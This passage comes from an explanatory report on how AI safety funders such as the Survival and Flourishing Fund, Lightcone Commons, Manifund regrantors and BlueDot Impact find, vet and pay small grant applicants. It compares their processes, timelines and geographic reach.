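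The funders decide how much Ana's enthusiasm counts by drawing similar curves for the Recommenders, based on whose judgment they trust. They make their own decisions last. Before committing another $1 million, a funder can use the simulation to see which projects would get it.

Habryka thinks it's important for funders to go last because Recommenders could otherwise game the system. Ana could pretend not to care about the research group and let Ben and Chloe pay $30,000 each for it. She would then have the full $60,000 for projects only she likes. A funder who notices can give her less to spend.

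Funders can also defer to a synthetic Recommender that averages everyone's opinions, so some of the money doesn't follow the preference for enthusiasm. According to Manifund, the synthetic Recommender accounted for $10.40 million of the $63.13 million recommended in the main round of 2026, about a sixth. An unusual project with a single supporter has a weaker claim on that money.

### How much time evaluators have

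Recommenders need time to understand a project before they can strongly favor it. The fund told Recommenders in its 2026 round to expect about 30 hours of work, which would allow nine minutes per proposal if divided evenly among 200 proposals.

One of the six main Recommenders criticized the round in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). The fund had asked them to spend an hour glancing at the top of each of 150 to 200 applications and scoring their interest from 0 to 4. That allows about 20 seconds per application, which the Recommender found impossible. The whole job took much longer than 30 hours, and they still didn't think they had read a single application in full, because the applications were so long. Recommenders often used AI summaries instead.

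Some Recommenders also had trouble expressing their views as curves. One experienced Recommender's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the Recommender changed some of them after the critic objected. A colleague who thought he might be that Recommender replied that the figure had made more sense in context, but he agreed with the criticism.

Survival and Flourishing Corp disputed parts of this account. It said Recommenders had to skim all the proposals but form opinions on only 50, and could divide the deeper investigations among themselves. If they spent all 30 hours on those 50, they would have 36 minutes for each. The company also pointed out that Speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026, so many projects didn't have to wait for the round's results. Recommendations came out on September 30, more than five months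 after the deadline.

The long form also takes up applicants' time. Chen, who applied in 2026, found it more complicated than any other application he had seen. A reader of the critique who was used to US National Institutes of Health applications, which can run to more than 100 pages, thought it was much easier. Survival and Flourishing Corp worries that a shorter form would attract more careless applications that would compete with good ones for attention. The time applicants spend on the form is harder to justify if Recommenders mostly read summaries.

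### Lightspeed Grants

In June 2023 Habryka's nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, opened Lightspeed Grants to give applicants an easier process. The application was supposed to take one or two hours. Individuals could apply without a fiscal sponsor, and Lightspeed found one for them if they needed it. It promised an answer within 60 days, or within 14 for people who explained why their request was urgent. The urgent grants came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculators, who could use their existing budgets.

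About five evaluators judged the other applications with a version of the S-Process. Lightcone and the funders chose these evaluators partly for their general reasoning ability and partly for knowing many of the likely applicants and references. This made it quicker to check people inside those networks, but didn't help applicants whom none of the evaluators had heard of.

Lightspeed received about 600 applications requesting about $150 million in total. The evaluators eventually recommended $9.62 million, or 6.4 percent of the money requested. The 3 percent figure that people sometimes cite is also a share of the money requested, and matches the $5 million budget that Lightspeed announced at the start. The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed 95 Lightspeed grants, ranging from $1,000 to $493,000, so about 16 percent of the applications were funded. The recipients included a few groups well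 outside the hubs, such as AI Safety Aachen in Germany.

The Lightspeed money came in two parts, the first about $5.7 million, close to the announced budget, and the second just under $4 million. Jaan Tallinn provided it and was also the largest funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round, which ran at the same time. Lightspeed decided first so that the other round could take its grants into account. Many organizations applied to both, which gave them a chance to persuade two separate groups of evaluators.

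Lightcone expected to hold more Lightspeed rounds but never did, and it doesn't seem to have given a reason. A shortage of funders is a plausible explanation. Tallinn supplied most of the money and already had another fund, so a second round would have depended on him again unless Lightcone found other donors. Habryka told Chen in 2026 that he was happy with Lightspeed, but that it had been designed and advertised around a good experience for grantees. He now wanted to focus on explaining the process to funders.

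### Lightcone Commons

By then Habryka thought the Survival and Flourishing Fund had become too cautious and had too many opinions about which grants to allow. The block on advocacy grants convinced him to build an alternative. On his new platform, Lightcone Commons, anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can use the S-Process. Funders and evaluators can't block each other's grants. Lightcone can refuse to handle a payment, but the funder can send the money directly.

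The process is much easier for small projects to enter. Applicants can be in any country, and according to Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Lightcone provides fiscal sponsorship for individuals whose work qualifies as charitable. Applicants describe their work, how they would use the money and who is involved, along with some practical details. They don't need a speculation grant to enter the round. Lightcone also imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so some people entered the first round without writing anything new.

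Getting the money to them can still be difficult. Habryka warned that he had found it almost impossible to send grants to Russia or India. A reader in India suggested that Lightcone pay for research under a contract instead, because different rules apply to payments for services. Habryka thought this might be a lot easier and said he would look into it.

Funders or evaluators share a project's cost in proportion to how much each has to give. Suppose one funder has $1 million to give and wants a project to receive $100,000, while another has $3 million and wants the same project to receive $150,000. They split the first $100,000 according to their budgets, so the first funder pays $25,000 and the second pays $75,000. The second funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

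Evaluators, unlike the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Recommenders, don't have to look at every application. Habryka wants them to focus on subjects they know well. An expert in AI policy, for example, can skip biology and spend the time on policy proposals. But an application could go unread if it doesn't interest any of the evaluators.

Lightcone's staff read every application first. They give each one a rating of one to five stars, label its subject, and attach a score from Pangram, a tool that estimates whether AI wrote a text. A reader asked whether these ratings would influence funding according to the staff's own preferences. Low ratings don't remove anyone from the round, but evaluators can skip applications and may well start with those with the most stars.

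By November 1, 2026, Lightcone Commons had 15 evaluators. At least five of them, including Habryka, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had also been Speculators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The other evaluators included Caleb Parikh, who had run the Long-Term Future Fund, and Lowe Lundin, who runs its successor. The same people may therefore evaluate someone who applies to several of these programs more than once. Evaluators can recommend projects that never applied.

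Funders pay 5 percent on top of their grants, with 3 percent going to Lightcone and 2 percent to the evaluators, though large funders get a discount. An evaluator who directs $1 million at the full rate earns $20,000 whether the money goes to one organization or to 50 small projects. But 50 projects take much longer to evaluate, so evaluators have some reason to prefer larger grants. Habryka expects new evaluators to spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting started and another 20 to 30 hours on each round.

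People who need money sooner may get it from a direct grantor, who acts much like a Speculator. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 allocated to that project in the next round goes back into the grantor's budget. Lightcone encourages funders to increase the budgets of grantors whose choices turn out very well, and to partly repay grantors for projects that almost succeeded in the round. Partial repayment would make it less costly to back projects that evaluators find hard to judge, but each funder decides whether to offer it. Direct grants were limited in the first round, but Habryka eventually wants most successful applicants to receive at least part of their money within one or two weeks.

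Funders can also run their own programs on the platform. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports research on AI systems that let people correct them. Manifund reports that the fund ran its first round by email and gave a total of $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. The fund is using Lightcone Commons for its second round.

Lightcone Commons' expected funding grew quickly before it had made any grants. Habryka told Chen he thought $10 million would be a good size for the first round. At the launch he expected $15 million to $25 million, with Tallinn and Moskovitz providing more than half of the early pledges. By November the estimate on the platform's website was about $45 million.

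Applications closed on August 23, and Habryka planned to announce the recommendations around October 23. Manifund found no list of recipients on November 1, although the prediction market Manifold announced that day that it would receive $275,000. No full list seems to have appeared by early December. Lightcone now hopes to run a round every month, up from one every three months when it launched.

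## How do Manifund's regrantors find and vet projects?

Each Manifund regrantor can commit money to a project alone, without a funding round or a panel of evaluators, and usually explains the grant publicly. By July 2026, 22 regrantors had given $5.1 million to 201 projects in 331 grants, an average of about $15,000 per grant, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give* (2026). The site's totals are much larger because other donors use it too. Manifund counted $7.05 million in donations of all kinds in the first ten months of 2026.

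### From proposal to payment

Suppose the two people in Nairobi post a proposal for their $20,000 training course. On the form, they explain what they want to achieve, how they would spend the money, who is on the team, how the project might fail and what other money they have raised. They set a funding goal of $20,000 and a minimum of, say, $8,000, which would pay for a shorter course. Anyone can read and comment on the proposal, and both regrantors and ordinary donors can offer money.

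A project can start once it raises its minimum, before it has all its funding. In 2024 Gavin Leech, a cofounder of the consultancy Arb Research, asked for $8,000 for a basic update to a survey of AI safety research, or $17,000 for a fuller one. Two regrantors gave him $9,000: Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how AI models work internally, and Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS. Other donors then added $12,000, and Coefficient (then Open Philanthropy) gave $5,000 after one of its staff read about the proposal, according to Jesse Richardson's *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025), a review of past grants for Manifund. Manifund has since written that Coefficient funded "the rest," which overstates Coefficient's share.

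Once a project has reached its minimum funding and the applicants have signed a grant agreement, Manifund's staff decide whether to approve the grant. They read the proposal to check whether US charity law allows the grant, and search briefly online to learn who the applicants are. They could easily miss a false credential, especially in a small request. For grants above about $10,000, they also rely on the donor or regrantor to know that the project is genuine. Outsiders can also raise concerns, which led Manifund to pause two of roughly its first 160 grants.

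Manifund's staff let regrantors decide whether a project is worth the money. Under its rules, Manifund can veto a grant for any reason, but it expects to defer to regrantors in most cases. It generally won't fund political campaigns or lobbying. It applies a stricter standard when regrantors support projects they advise or work on, and it generally doesn't let them pay their own salaries.

After approval, the applicants can withdraw the money. Manifund handles the fiscal sponsorship, so the two people in Nairobi wouldn't have to find a sponsor first, as they would at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But no regrantor has to read their proposal, so it can stay unfunded without anyone who has a budget looking at it. The Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, assigned applications to a manager.

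### Who gets a budget

When the program began in 2023, 14 regrantors had budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. An anonymous donor who had given $1.5 million nominated the regrantors with $400,000 budgets, and Manifund's team chose those with $50,000. Austin Chen and his wife, Rachel Weinberg, who was building the site, were on the team and each took a $50,000 budget.

An anonymous commenter objected that Weinberg was inexperienced and seemed to have received her budget because of the relationship. Chen replied that the two of them needed to make grants themselves to improve the site, and that they had told their main donor in advance. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and that nobody else would have hired her as a grantmaker. She still thought it was the right decision, because she had found many small things to fix by making grants.

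Manifund now wants each regrantor to have at least one of taste, deal flow and hustle, and preferably more. Taste means good judgment of people and projects. Deal flow is a supply of promising projects, often from the regrantor's day job, and hustle is the energy to go out and find more. When Manifund chose its 2025 regrantors, it hoped they would spend at least five hours a month on the work. It preferred people who didn't already have easy access to funding, and wanted regrantors to cover different places, such as the Bay Area, Washington, London and China.

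Budgets can grow during the year. By March 2026, Nanda's budget for the 2025 program was $350,000, Joel Becker's was $200,000 and Leech's was $150,000, according to a copy of Manifund's page in Longterm Wiki's *Manifund Regranting Program*. Becker's Manifund profile shows he received another $150,000 at about the time he gave almost exactly that amount to Lyptus Research, a group in Sydney, so Manifund may have increased his budget to fund that grant.

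Manifund's pages usually say where regrantors work but not where they live. The table covers the 2025 program, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026 and gave away $2.0 million. The last column is a count from Manifund's list of 146 grants.

| Regrantor | Work during the program | Employer's main base | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Kidd | MATS | Berkeley | 38 |
| Austin Chen | Manifund | San Francisco | 30 |
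| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | London | 22 |
| Joel Becker | METR, which evaluates AI models | Berkeley | 11 |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming | London | 10 |
| Gavin Leech | Arb Research | Unclear | 9 |
| Marcus Abramovitch | Finance; at Mechanize by 2026 | Unclear | 7 |
| Thomas Larsen | AI Futures Project, a forecasting group | Berkeley | 5 |
| Lauren Mangla | Constellation, a research center | Berkeley | 4 |
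| Richard Ngo | Independent researcher | None | 3 |
| Ethan Perez | Anthropic | San Francisco | 2 |
| Alexandra Bates | Unclear | Unclear | 2 |

Two other regrantors gave $100 each. People with employers in the Bay Area or London made at least 122 of the 146 grants, and Kidd, Chen and Nanda made 90 of them. But regrantors can have contacts far from their employers. Kidd, for example, wrote in a Manifund comment that he often worked from FAR Labs, an office in Berkeley, but also advised AI Safety ANZ, which covers Australia and New Zealand. In May 2026 he made two small grants for travel to New Zealand's first AI safety conference.

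A reader of the 2023 announcement complained that none of the regrantors seemed to come from Africa or Latin America. One regrantor replied that they lived in Latin America and that this had "basically no effect" on what they funded. Weinberg, however, was disappointed to have so few regrantors even from the UK, and explained that Manifund was in San Francisco and its team knew more people there.

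The same gap appears in the list of people Manifund would like as regrantors in 2026, many of whom hadn't yet agreed. The list's category for people whose networks reach other countries, fields or age groups contains only one name, a student on leave to work at Constellation. Manifund acknowledged that the list needed more such people.

The size of the 2026 program depends on fundraising. With $2 million, Manifund would give 10 to 15 regrantors about $100,000 each to start with. With $5 million, it would give $200,000 to each of 15 experienced regrantors and $50,000 to each of 20 others. It also invites people with at least $50,000 of their own to give it away through the site. Leo Gao tried something similar with a program of $10,000 grants for unusual ideas, and had made ten by the time Manifund published *Find funding fast* (2026).

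### Projects that regrantors already know

The largest recipient in the 2025 program was Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how the world should prepare for superintelligent AI. Nanda asked it to apply and gave it $200,000 in February 2026. Perez added $100,000 and wrote that Forethought's work had opened up new areas for his own safety research. Three more regrantors brought the total to $365,000, almost a fifth of the money the program gave away.

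Nanda and Perez could judge Forethought quickly because they knew its work, but much larger funders knew it too. Forethought reported in its proposal that it had raised $5.2 million in the previous 12 months and that Longview and Coefficient had evaluated and endorsed it. Manifund advises regrantors to favor small groups, because an organization that has raised more than $1 million is probably already known to large funders. Bates thought Forethought was still somewhat short of money, which may have justified the grants, but the regrantors hadn't discovered a project that others had missed.

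Becker came closer to that in 2023 with Robert Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious. Long had experiments in mind but wasn't sure whether to ask for the desk and AI model access he needed. Becker prompted him to ask for funding and paid him $7,200 for five weeks of work. Long later founded Eleos AI, which studies AI welfare and has raised more than $2 million.

Regrantors also often find projects through mentoring. Nanda meets new researchers by supervising them. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, mentored Jesse Hoogland at MATS and then, in 2023, became the main funder of Hoogland's new research group, Timaeus. Richardson considers this the ideal use of regranting, because donors may know that Hubinger is an expert but can't know which of his former students are promising.

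### Projects from people they don't know

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, reached Manifund by posting a proposal. He had built Neuronpedia, which began as an online game in which players tried to explain what individual parts of a language model respond to. Chen gave him $2,500 in 2023. Lin had requested much more, although Manifund now describes this as a $2,500 proposal. He reduced his request by $25,000 after he won another grant.

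In a public comment still on Neuronpedia's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen says he was persuaded because Lin had built a working site before asking for money and had a long record of finishing useful apps. Chen, who runs an offshoot of a web company, was also confident that the site was well made, and estimated that the work would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the open market. He was much less sure that it would help AI safety, and asked regrantors with technical expertise for their opinions. Another commenter enjoyed the game but couldn't see its use for safety.

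Lin later dropped the game and turned Neuronpedia into a research tool that DeepMind and Anthropic use. The Long-Term Future Fund and others supported it. Chen apparently hadn't known Lin, so the case shows that a stranger can succeed with finished work that a regrantor can judge. It is weaker evidence about distance, because Lin's budget included California taxes.

It's unclear how often strangers get funded, because Manifund doesn't seem to publish how regrantors found each project. Becker guesses in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that regrantors first discovered most funded projects outside the platform. He had expected his large professional network to be his main advantage, but of his own eight grants from 2023, only one came from asking that network for recommendations, and only one depended on something he would have known anyway.

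Becker thinks he needed more in-person conversations, since people who recommend projects don't usually look for new ones. His $50,000 budget was also too small to act on suggestions that a particular person start an organization. A researcher in a distant city who hopes to be mentioned in such conversations has a similar problem, and can't easily start one online because Manifund asks people not to request donations on regrantors' profiles. A moderator has removed at least one such request from Nanda's profile.

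### How regrantors judge a project

Regrantors don't follow a common procedure. Larsen consulted several people he trusted before giving $40,000 to a project about how AI systems should reason about agents they can't communicate with. Becker relied heavily on his colleagues' opinions when vetting Lyptus. Leech put $97,000 into a feature film about people gradually losing power to AI, partly because he could confirm the filmmaker's claim that AI tools made his work about ten times cheaper.

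Regrantors also ask why nobody else has funded a project. If they fund what several careful funders have passed over, they may end up supporting projects that those funders had good reason to reject. Nanda wrote that this wasn't a concern with a blogging fellowship he supported, because it fell into a gap between existing funders. Becker looked for projects that were too small, too obscure or too politically awkward for other funders. When he thought another regrantor could judge a project more easily, he left it to them.

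Becker estimated that a process like his would normally take about 59 hours, with a range of 42 to 85. Spread over his eight grants, which totaled about $51,000, that is more than seven hours per grant, including time spent on projects he rejected. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers had about three hours per application. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the fund's managers had to process every application, while Becker could ignore most proposals.

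### Is regranting a good way to give small grants?

Manifund's first argument for regranting is speed. A regrantor doesn't need a committee's agreement, and the money can arrive within a week of the decision. Regrantors can also encourage people to ask for money, as Becker did with Long. Hoogland said that Manifund's early support let Timaeus start months sooner and that the public endorsements helped with later funders.

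Another argument for regranting is that many people with small budgets can notice more than a few professionals can. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Becker's experience partly supports this. He worries that an individual regrantor quickly runs out of good projects, which makes the early grants look unusually strong. If he is right, recruiting new regrantors makes more sense than continuing to increase the budgets of successful ones, and Manifund does both.

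Manifund cites Timaeus as evidence that the program works. Four regrantors gave Timaeus $143,200 in 2023, and it later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund treats the early grants like shares in a startup and calculates that they would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million total cost of its regranting. This shows that regrantors backed a group that a much larger funder later valued, but it doesn't measure how much safer Timaeus made AI or how much of its success depended on the regrantors. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have received its other funding anyway.

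Critics of the model can point to thin vetting, since a large grant sometimes requires only one person's judgment and a brief check by Manifund. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research organization, for a new test of AI models, although the public proposal contained very little detail for confidentiality reasons. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 to a publication that his own organization was starting. Richardson called both grants poor fits for regranting. He thought the money for the publication was reasonably spent, but that donors who wanted to support Hendrycks's organization could have given to it directly. Hendrycks disputed the example because the publication was only a few weeks old.

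Manifund argues that publicity makes up for some of this. Anyone can examine a regrantor's record, and donors can move their money to another regrantor. Becker says he thought harder about grants than about his private donations, partly because he didn't want to look foolish in front of colleagues. But publicity works best when readers know something about the project. If a regrantor supports a course in Nairobi, few Manifund commenters are likely to know whether the organizers are any good.

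Regrantors also have other jobs. Chen noticed that Manifund's less suitable grants tended to be large ones to established organizations from a single, extremely busy regrantor. Of the first ten people Manifund announced for 2025, three don't appear in its list of grants: Aidan O'Gara of Longview, Tamay Besiroglu of Mechanize and Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force. But Chen says that busy people are often busy because they are competent and well connected, and that famous regrantors make it easier to raise money. For 2025 Manifund chose more regrantors and gave them smaller budgets, which reduces the damage when one of them is inactive.

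Regrantors may also copy each other. Richardson would have been happier with the Epoch grant if several regrantors had contributed, as they did for Timaeus, because that would show that several experts approved. But Manifund has since explained that Weinberg and Kidd gave to Timaeus because of Hubinger's grant and endorsement, so the three grants were weaker evidence than three separate evaluations would have been. Becker also saw other regrantors defer to his reasoning, and took this as a sign that his judgment was good.

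Chen has also seen the opposite problem, when several regrantors thought Timaeus and Apollo were obviously good but each waited for someone else to pay. Most grants still come from a single regrantor, so copying can't explain most decisions. Copying probably matters most for unknown groups, because one regrantor's approval can bring in several others, who have nothing to follow if nobody makes the first offer.

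### The Falcon Fund and the plan for scouts

In April 2026 Manifund launched the Falcon Fund, which Marcus Abramovitch runs without pay. It applies the regranting model to animal welfare, with a particular interest in how advanced AI will affect animals. Abramovitch alone decides on grants and aims to make each decision within a week. Most grants are between $25,000 and $150,000. Manifund hoped to raise $2 million by mid-May. In September it renewed the call for proposals, offering $500,000. By then the fund had given $140,000 to five projects.

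The fund is of little use to most AI safety projects because their work doesn't involve animals. It accepts public proposals, and its page listed 17 on November 1. But Abramovitch said at the launch that he would mainly approach promising people himself, and he finds them through his own network.

Manifund has also considered looking for applicants more actively. In its 2026 invitation to people who want to regrant their own money, it mentioned a possible scouting or referral program. Another idea was a database of everyone in AI safety, which language models would search for people who ought to apply. Neither seems to have started. Manifund's November 1 funder bulletin doesn't mention them, and there is no application page for scouts. In June, Kidd gave about $4,000 to AI Safety Roster, a searchable directory similar to the proposed database, but it's unclear whether Manifund plans to use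 it.

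## What have the fast, high-volume programs of 2026 changed?

BlueDot Impact made about 1,250 grants in the first ten months of 2026, more than the Long-Term Future Fund made in nine years. In the same year, grantmaking.ai received 581 applications in one round, and a foundation in Berlin began taking short proposals from anywhere in the world. Applicants don't need to know a grantmaker to apply to any of these programs. But reviewers still need some reason to trust a stranger, and BlueDot often gets it from its own online courses.

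### Small sums in five days

Rapid Grants, the smallest grants BlueDot Impact offers, pay up to $20,000 for work on AI safety or biosecurity, including living costs, computing power, events and travel. According to BlueDot's *Rapid Grants*, applicants need about 15 minutes to describe a plan and a budget, and get a decision in about five days. BlueDot looks for a worthwhile direction, evidence that the applicant can make progress, and a clear use for the money. Recipients send a short report within 60 days of finishing.

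BlueDot's other grants run from $20,000 to $200,000. Career Transition Grants, which began in May 2026, support people who want to move into AI safety or biosecurity full-time. Seed Grants pay for the first 6 to 12 months of a new project or organization, and Media Grants are for journalists, writers and other creators. BlueDot takes about four weeks to decide on Seed and Media Grants.

By November 1, 2026, Manifund counted 1,276 BlueDot grants worth $9.15 million. Of these, 1,181 were Rapid Grants, worth $3.5 million in total. The other 95 were Career Transition Grants, which made up 7 percent of the grants but 62 percent of the money ($5.65 million).

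That count left out Seed Grants because BlueDot hadn't published a total for them. By late November, BlueDot Impact's *Grants* listed 19 Seed Grants worth $1.5 million and 11 Media Grants worth $803,000. Rapid Grants had risen to about 1,360, but Career Transition Grants had fallen to 84. BlueDot doesn't explain the fall, and may have moved some grants into its newer programs. Outsiders can't easily check, because even the public list of Rapid Grants is incomplete, with 851 entries worth $2.09 million on November 1.

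BlueDot now routinely makes test grants, which the Long-Term Future Fund has made occasionally. Between October 15 and November 1, BlueDot's total grew by 104 Rapid Grants, or about nine per working day. It typically risks a few thousand dollars on each project, and recipients whose projects succeed have a result to show when they ask for more money. It's unclear how many people make these decisions. BlueDot's site lists 18 staff, including two "Talent Investors," and nobody's title mentions grants.

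The two people in Nairobi could apply to BlueDot for either a Rapid Grant or a Seed Grant, since the $20,000 they need is the most a Rapid Grant pays and the least a Seed Grant normally pays. BlueDot redirects applicants who pick the wrong program. It can send grants to Kenya, but not to 23 other countries and territories, including India, China, Russia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Someone in Bangalore can still take a BlueDot course.

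### How a course can stand in for an introduction

Under the original rules in BlueDot Impact's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*, only current participants and facilitators of BlueDot's courses could apply for Rapid Grants. The grants covered costs such as web hosting and recruiting people for experiments, and usually didn't pay applicants for their time. BlueDot made 27 of these grants in 2024 and 2025, totaling $12,012.

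When BlueDot Impact widened the program, it had recently made 77 grants totaling just over $50,000, an average of about $650. Most had gone to course participants and facilitators doing technical research, who typically received a few hundred dollars for computing power or access to commercial AI models. BlueDot found many of these projects through its Technical AI Safety Project Sprint, a course in which people build a portfolio by doing their own project. It then raised the limit to $10,000, with a possible phone call for requests above $5,000, and later raised it to $20,000.

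BlueDot no longer requires Rapid Grant applicants to take a course, but it says they are more likely to get a grant if they have taken or facilitated one, or are active in the AI safety or biosecurity community. For an engineer in Lima with no local AI safety group, taking a course is probably easier than becoming active in the community. By the end of a project course, the engineer has a piece of work anyone can read and a facilitator who has seen how they work. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers looked for the same two things, but applicants often got them through jobs or programs in the hubs.

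Course participants may also hear about funding without looking for it. BlueDot's staff approached some early recipients and suggested that they apply for funding for work they were already doing, though staff could do this only for people they had noticed.

Completing a course takes much longer than filling out the application form. BlueDot's biosecurity course, for example, takes 30 hours, according to *Biosecurity course*, a listing on an effective altruism opportunities board. That is still a small commitment compared with moving to Berkeley to meet people. But taking a course may not be enough to stand out. BlueDot has trained more than 6,000 people, according to its job advertisement *Head of Operations*, so its staff can't know all of them well.

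BlueDot doesn't seem to publish how many people apply for grants, how many succeed, or how many recipients took a course first, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The early grants show only that people already on the courses received most of the money when the program was still built around them.

### What changed when Coefficient handed over its career grants

Coefficient's program for people changing careers moved to BlueDot in stages. From May 2026 the two organizations evaluated applications together, and Coefficient made the final decisions. BlueDot took over on September 4, supported by a grant from Coefficient.

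Applicants now get an answer sooner. Coefficient aimed to review proposals within six weeks, while BlueDot takes about two. Coefficient already had a short application, with a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, plus a budget, a CV and any university transcripts. BlueDot's takes about 45 minutes and puts more weight on recent work. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* asks for recent concrete action, such as research, writing or organizing, and accepts strong work from other fields.

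If an application looks promising, BlueDot may contact a reference, consult an expert or ask a follow-up question. It interviews some applicants before deciding. Recipients can't keep even a part-time job, and they send weekly updates on what they have produced and learned. Most small grants involve less supervision. The extra supervision could help someone who has no colleagues nearby, though someone who already knows what to do may find it a burden.

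Coefficient paid for graduate study, but BlueDot's new program generally won't fund a master's degree or a PhD, because BlueDot thinks most people have more direct routes into the field. Two of the four past recipients profiled in Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* used their grants for degrees that would have needed an exception under BlueDot's rules. Alexandra Souly took a BlueDot course while working as a software engineer, then used a grant for a master's at University College London and later joined the UK AI Security Institute. Cecil Abungu used his grant for a PhD at Cambridge, which he combined with work for a program that trains African researchers in AI governance.

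Coefficient also accepted applicants from any country and listed no places where it couldn't send money. It may have had trouble paying people in India too, as Oliver Habryka did, but people there could still apply. It now refers people who want to change careers to a funder that can't pay them in India or China.

### The move to San Francisco

BlueDot moved its headquarters from London to San Francisco in 2026. It is building a campus there for more than 200 people and expects to grow from about 20 staff to about 50 over the next year. Applicants in cities such as Lima or Nairobi still apply online to a funder based in one of the two hubs.

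Some of BlueDot's newer programs, however, require travel. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* describes the Deep Field Fellowship, eight weeks of full-time training in San Francisco that next runs in February and March 2027. BlueDot pays for flights, housing and food. It also covers expenses for Incubator Week, in which people spend five days in the city trying out a new organization with a possible cofounder. BlueDot offers up to $200,000 to those whose pitches it backs, and pays within two weeks if they make good progress.

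Founders can ask for the same amount through a Seed Grant without leaving home. BlueDot also offers to introduce Seed Grant recipients to Coefficient and Longview. But Incubator Week participants spend five days with BlueDot's staff and other founders, contact that distant applicants usually lack. The first 50 participants raised more than $10 million from outside funders. Some would probably have raised money anyway, and BlueDot hasn't published a similar figure for Seed Grants.

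Free flights help people who couldn't otherwise afford to attend, but not those who can't get a visa or leave a family for eight weeks. In October, BlueDot and the startup program Entrepreneurs First announced Fulcrum, an alternative for some of these people. It starts with a seven-day remote challenge, and BlueDot will consider every finisher for a grant.

### A round in public

grantmaking.ai tried to make strangers easier to judge by putting most of each application online. Anton Makiievskyi paid for its $1 million round, and Manifund sent out the grants. Brooks (2026), in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, invited requests for $5,000 to $50,000 on June 29 and aimed to decide them by July 28. Individuals could apply without a charity or company behind them.

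Anyone could comment on an application or endorse it. Applicants could keep some sensitive details private, and other funders could ask to see the reviewers' private comments. A reader worried that early comments or familiar names would sway the reviewers. The organizers had considered hiding each reviewer's scores from the others, but decided not to in this round.

The organizers rejected 143 of the 581 applications at screening. Reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received grants, or 5.7 percent of all applications. At least 58 endorsed projects therefore received no grant. Before the results, a commenter in the launch discussion had suggested that there was plenty of funding but a shortage of great applicants. The endorsements are some evidence that this round could have used more money, although a reviewer might endorse a project without thinking it deserved a full grant.

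The three reviewers, Ryan Kidd, Gavin Leech and Marcus Abramovitch, were all Manifund regrantors and had made 54 of the 146 grants in Manifund's 2025 program. If they had divided the applications equally, each would have had 194 to read in a month, on top of other work. The round didn't give applicants new judges, but it did give them a deadline by which someone would consider their proposals, which Manifund doesn't promise.

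The organizers set aside $100,000 of the budget for the people who wrote the best comments to regrant. In principle, a researcher in Nairobi could become a regrantor this way without being nominated by a donor or knowing Manifund's staff. Manifund reports that all $1 million went to the 33 projects, which presumably includes the commenters' grants, but that total doesn't show who the commenters were or what they funded.

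The team had hoped to give about $1 million a month if the first round went well. According to Manifund, the team wrote in an August 14 retrospective that it had many ideas but needed time to finalize its plans. By November 1 it hadn't announced a second round.

Applicants who received nothing may still have gained from applying, because Lightcone Commons also considered applications from grantmaking.ai. Successful applicants agreed to publish quarterly updates, so future funders can see what they did with the money.

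### A fund in Berlin, a blog and some microgrants

The GTR AI Safety Fund is unusual because its staff work outside both hubs. In 2023, Jan Beckers and his sister Lisa founded the Berlin foundation that runs it. His €50 million is meant to last three to seven years, or roughly €7 million to €17 million a year. The fund accepts applicants at any career stage, wherever they live, and its subjects range from loss of control over AI to international agreements and the gradual effects of AI on human development.

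Applicants send a CV and a proposal of one to three pages. The fund aims to reply within 21 days with a decision or an invitation to a call. People can also nominate someone by email.

A day after the fund opened, the company Mercor announced $5 million for AI safety research, but only for applicants in the US or UK. GTR's rules are much more open, but it hasn't published the number, size or location of its grants, so it is too early to say whether the money will be spread more widely. The foundation's earlier recipients include both Safe AI Germany and Apollo Research in London. Its team page lists four people, so it may find German groups easiest to assess.

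ACX Grants, run by the blogger Scott Alexander, show that an online community can also form around a blog. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 42 grants from 654 applications, or 6.4 percent. Most of the grants were unrelated to AI safety. Those that were related included $65,000 for Good Ancestors Australia, which works with politicians on AI policy, and $30,000 for a team that explains advanced AI scenarios to European Union policymakers.

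The Australian group grew out of work that Alexander first supported in 2021 with a grant to Nathan Ashby, a commenter on his blog. Commenting may have helped Ashby the way a BlueDot course helps others, although Alexander doesn't say so. Alexander also rejected some good ideas in 2025 because he and his evaluators couldn't investigate them deeply enough to feel comfortable. Although he has many distant readers, he is short of evaluation time, as the Long-Term Future Fund is.

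Leo Gao's first ten $10,000 grants for unusual ideas went mainly to technical AI safety. The program's Manifund page lists proposals for a tool to verify computer code and for staff salaries at PauseAI UK, but doesn't show which proposals he funded.

### What a stranger has to provide

The programs differ in what they require besides a good idea. The table leaves out ACX Grants and Gao's program, which have published less about their requirements.

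| Program | Written application | References and interviews | What becomes public | Attendance in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | About 15 minutes | None mentioned; a call is possible for larger requests | Many recipients appear in a list | None |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | About 45 minutes | A reference if useful; interviews for some | Not stated | None |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | About 45 minutes | Not stated | Not stated | None |
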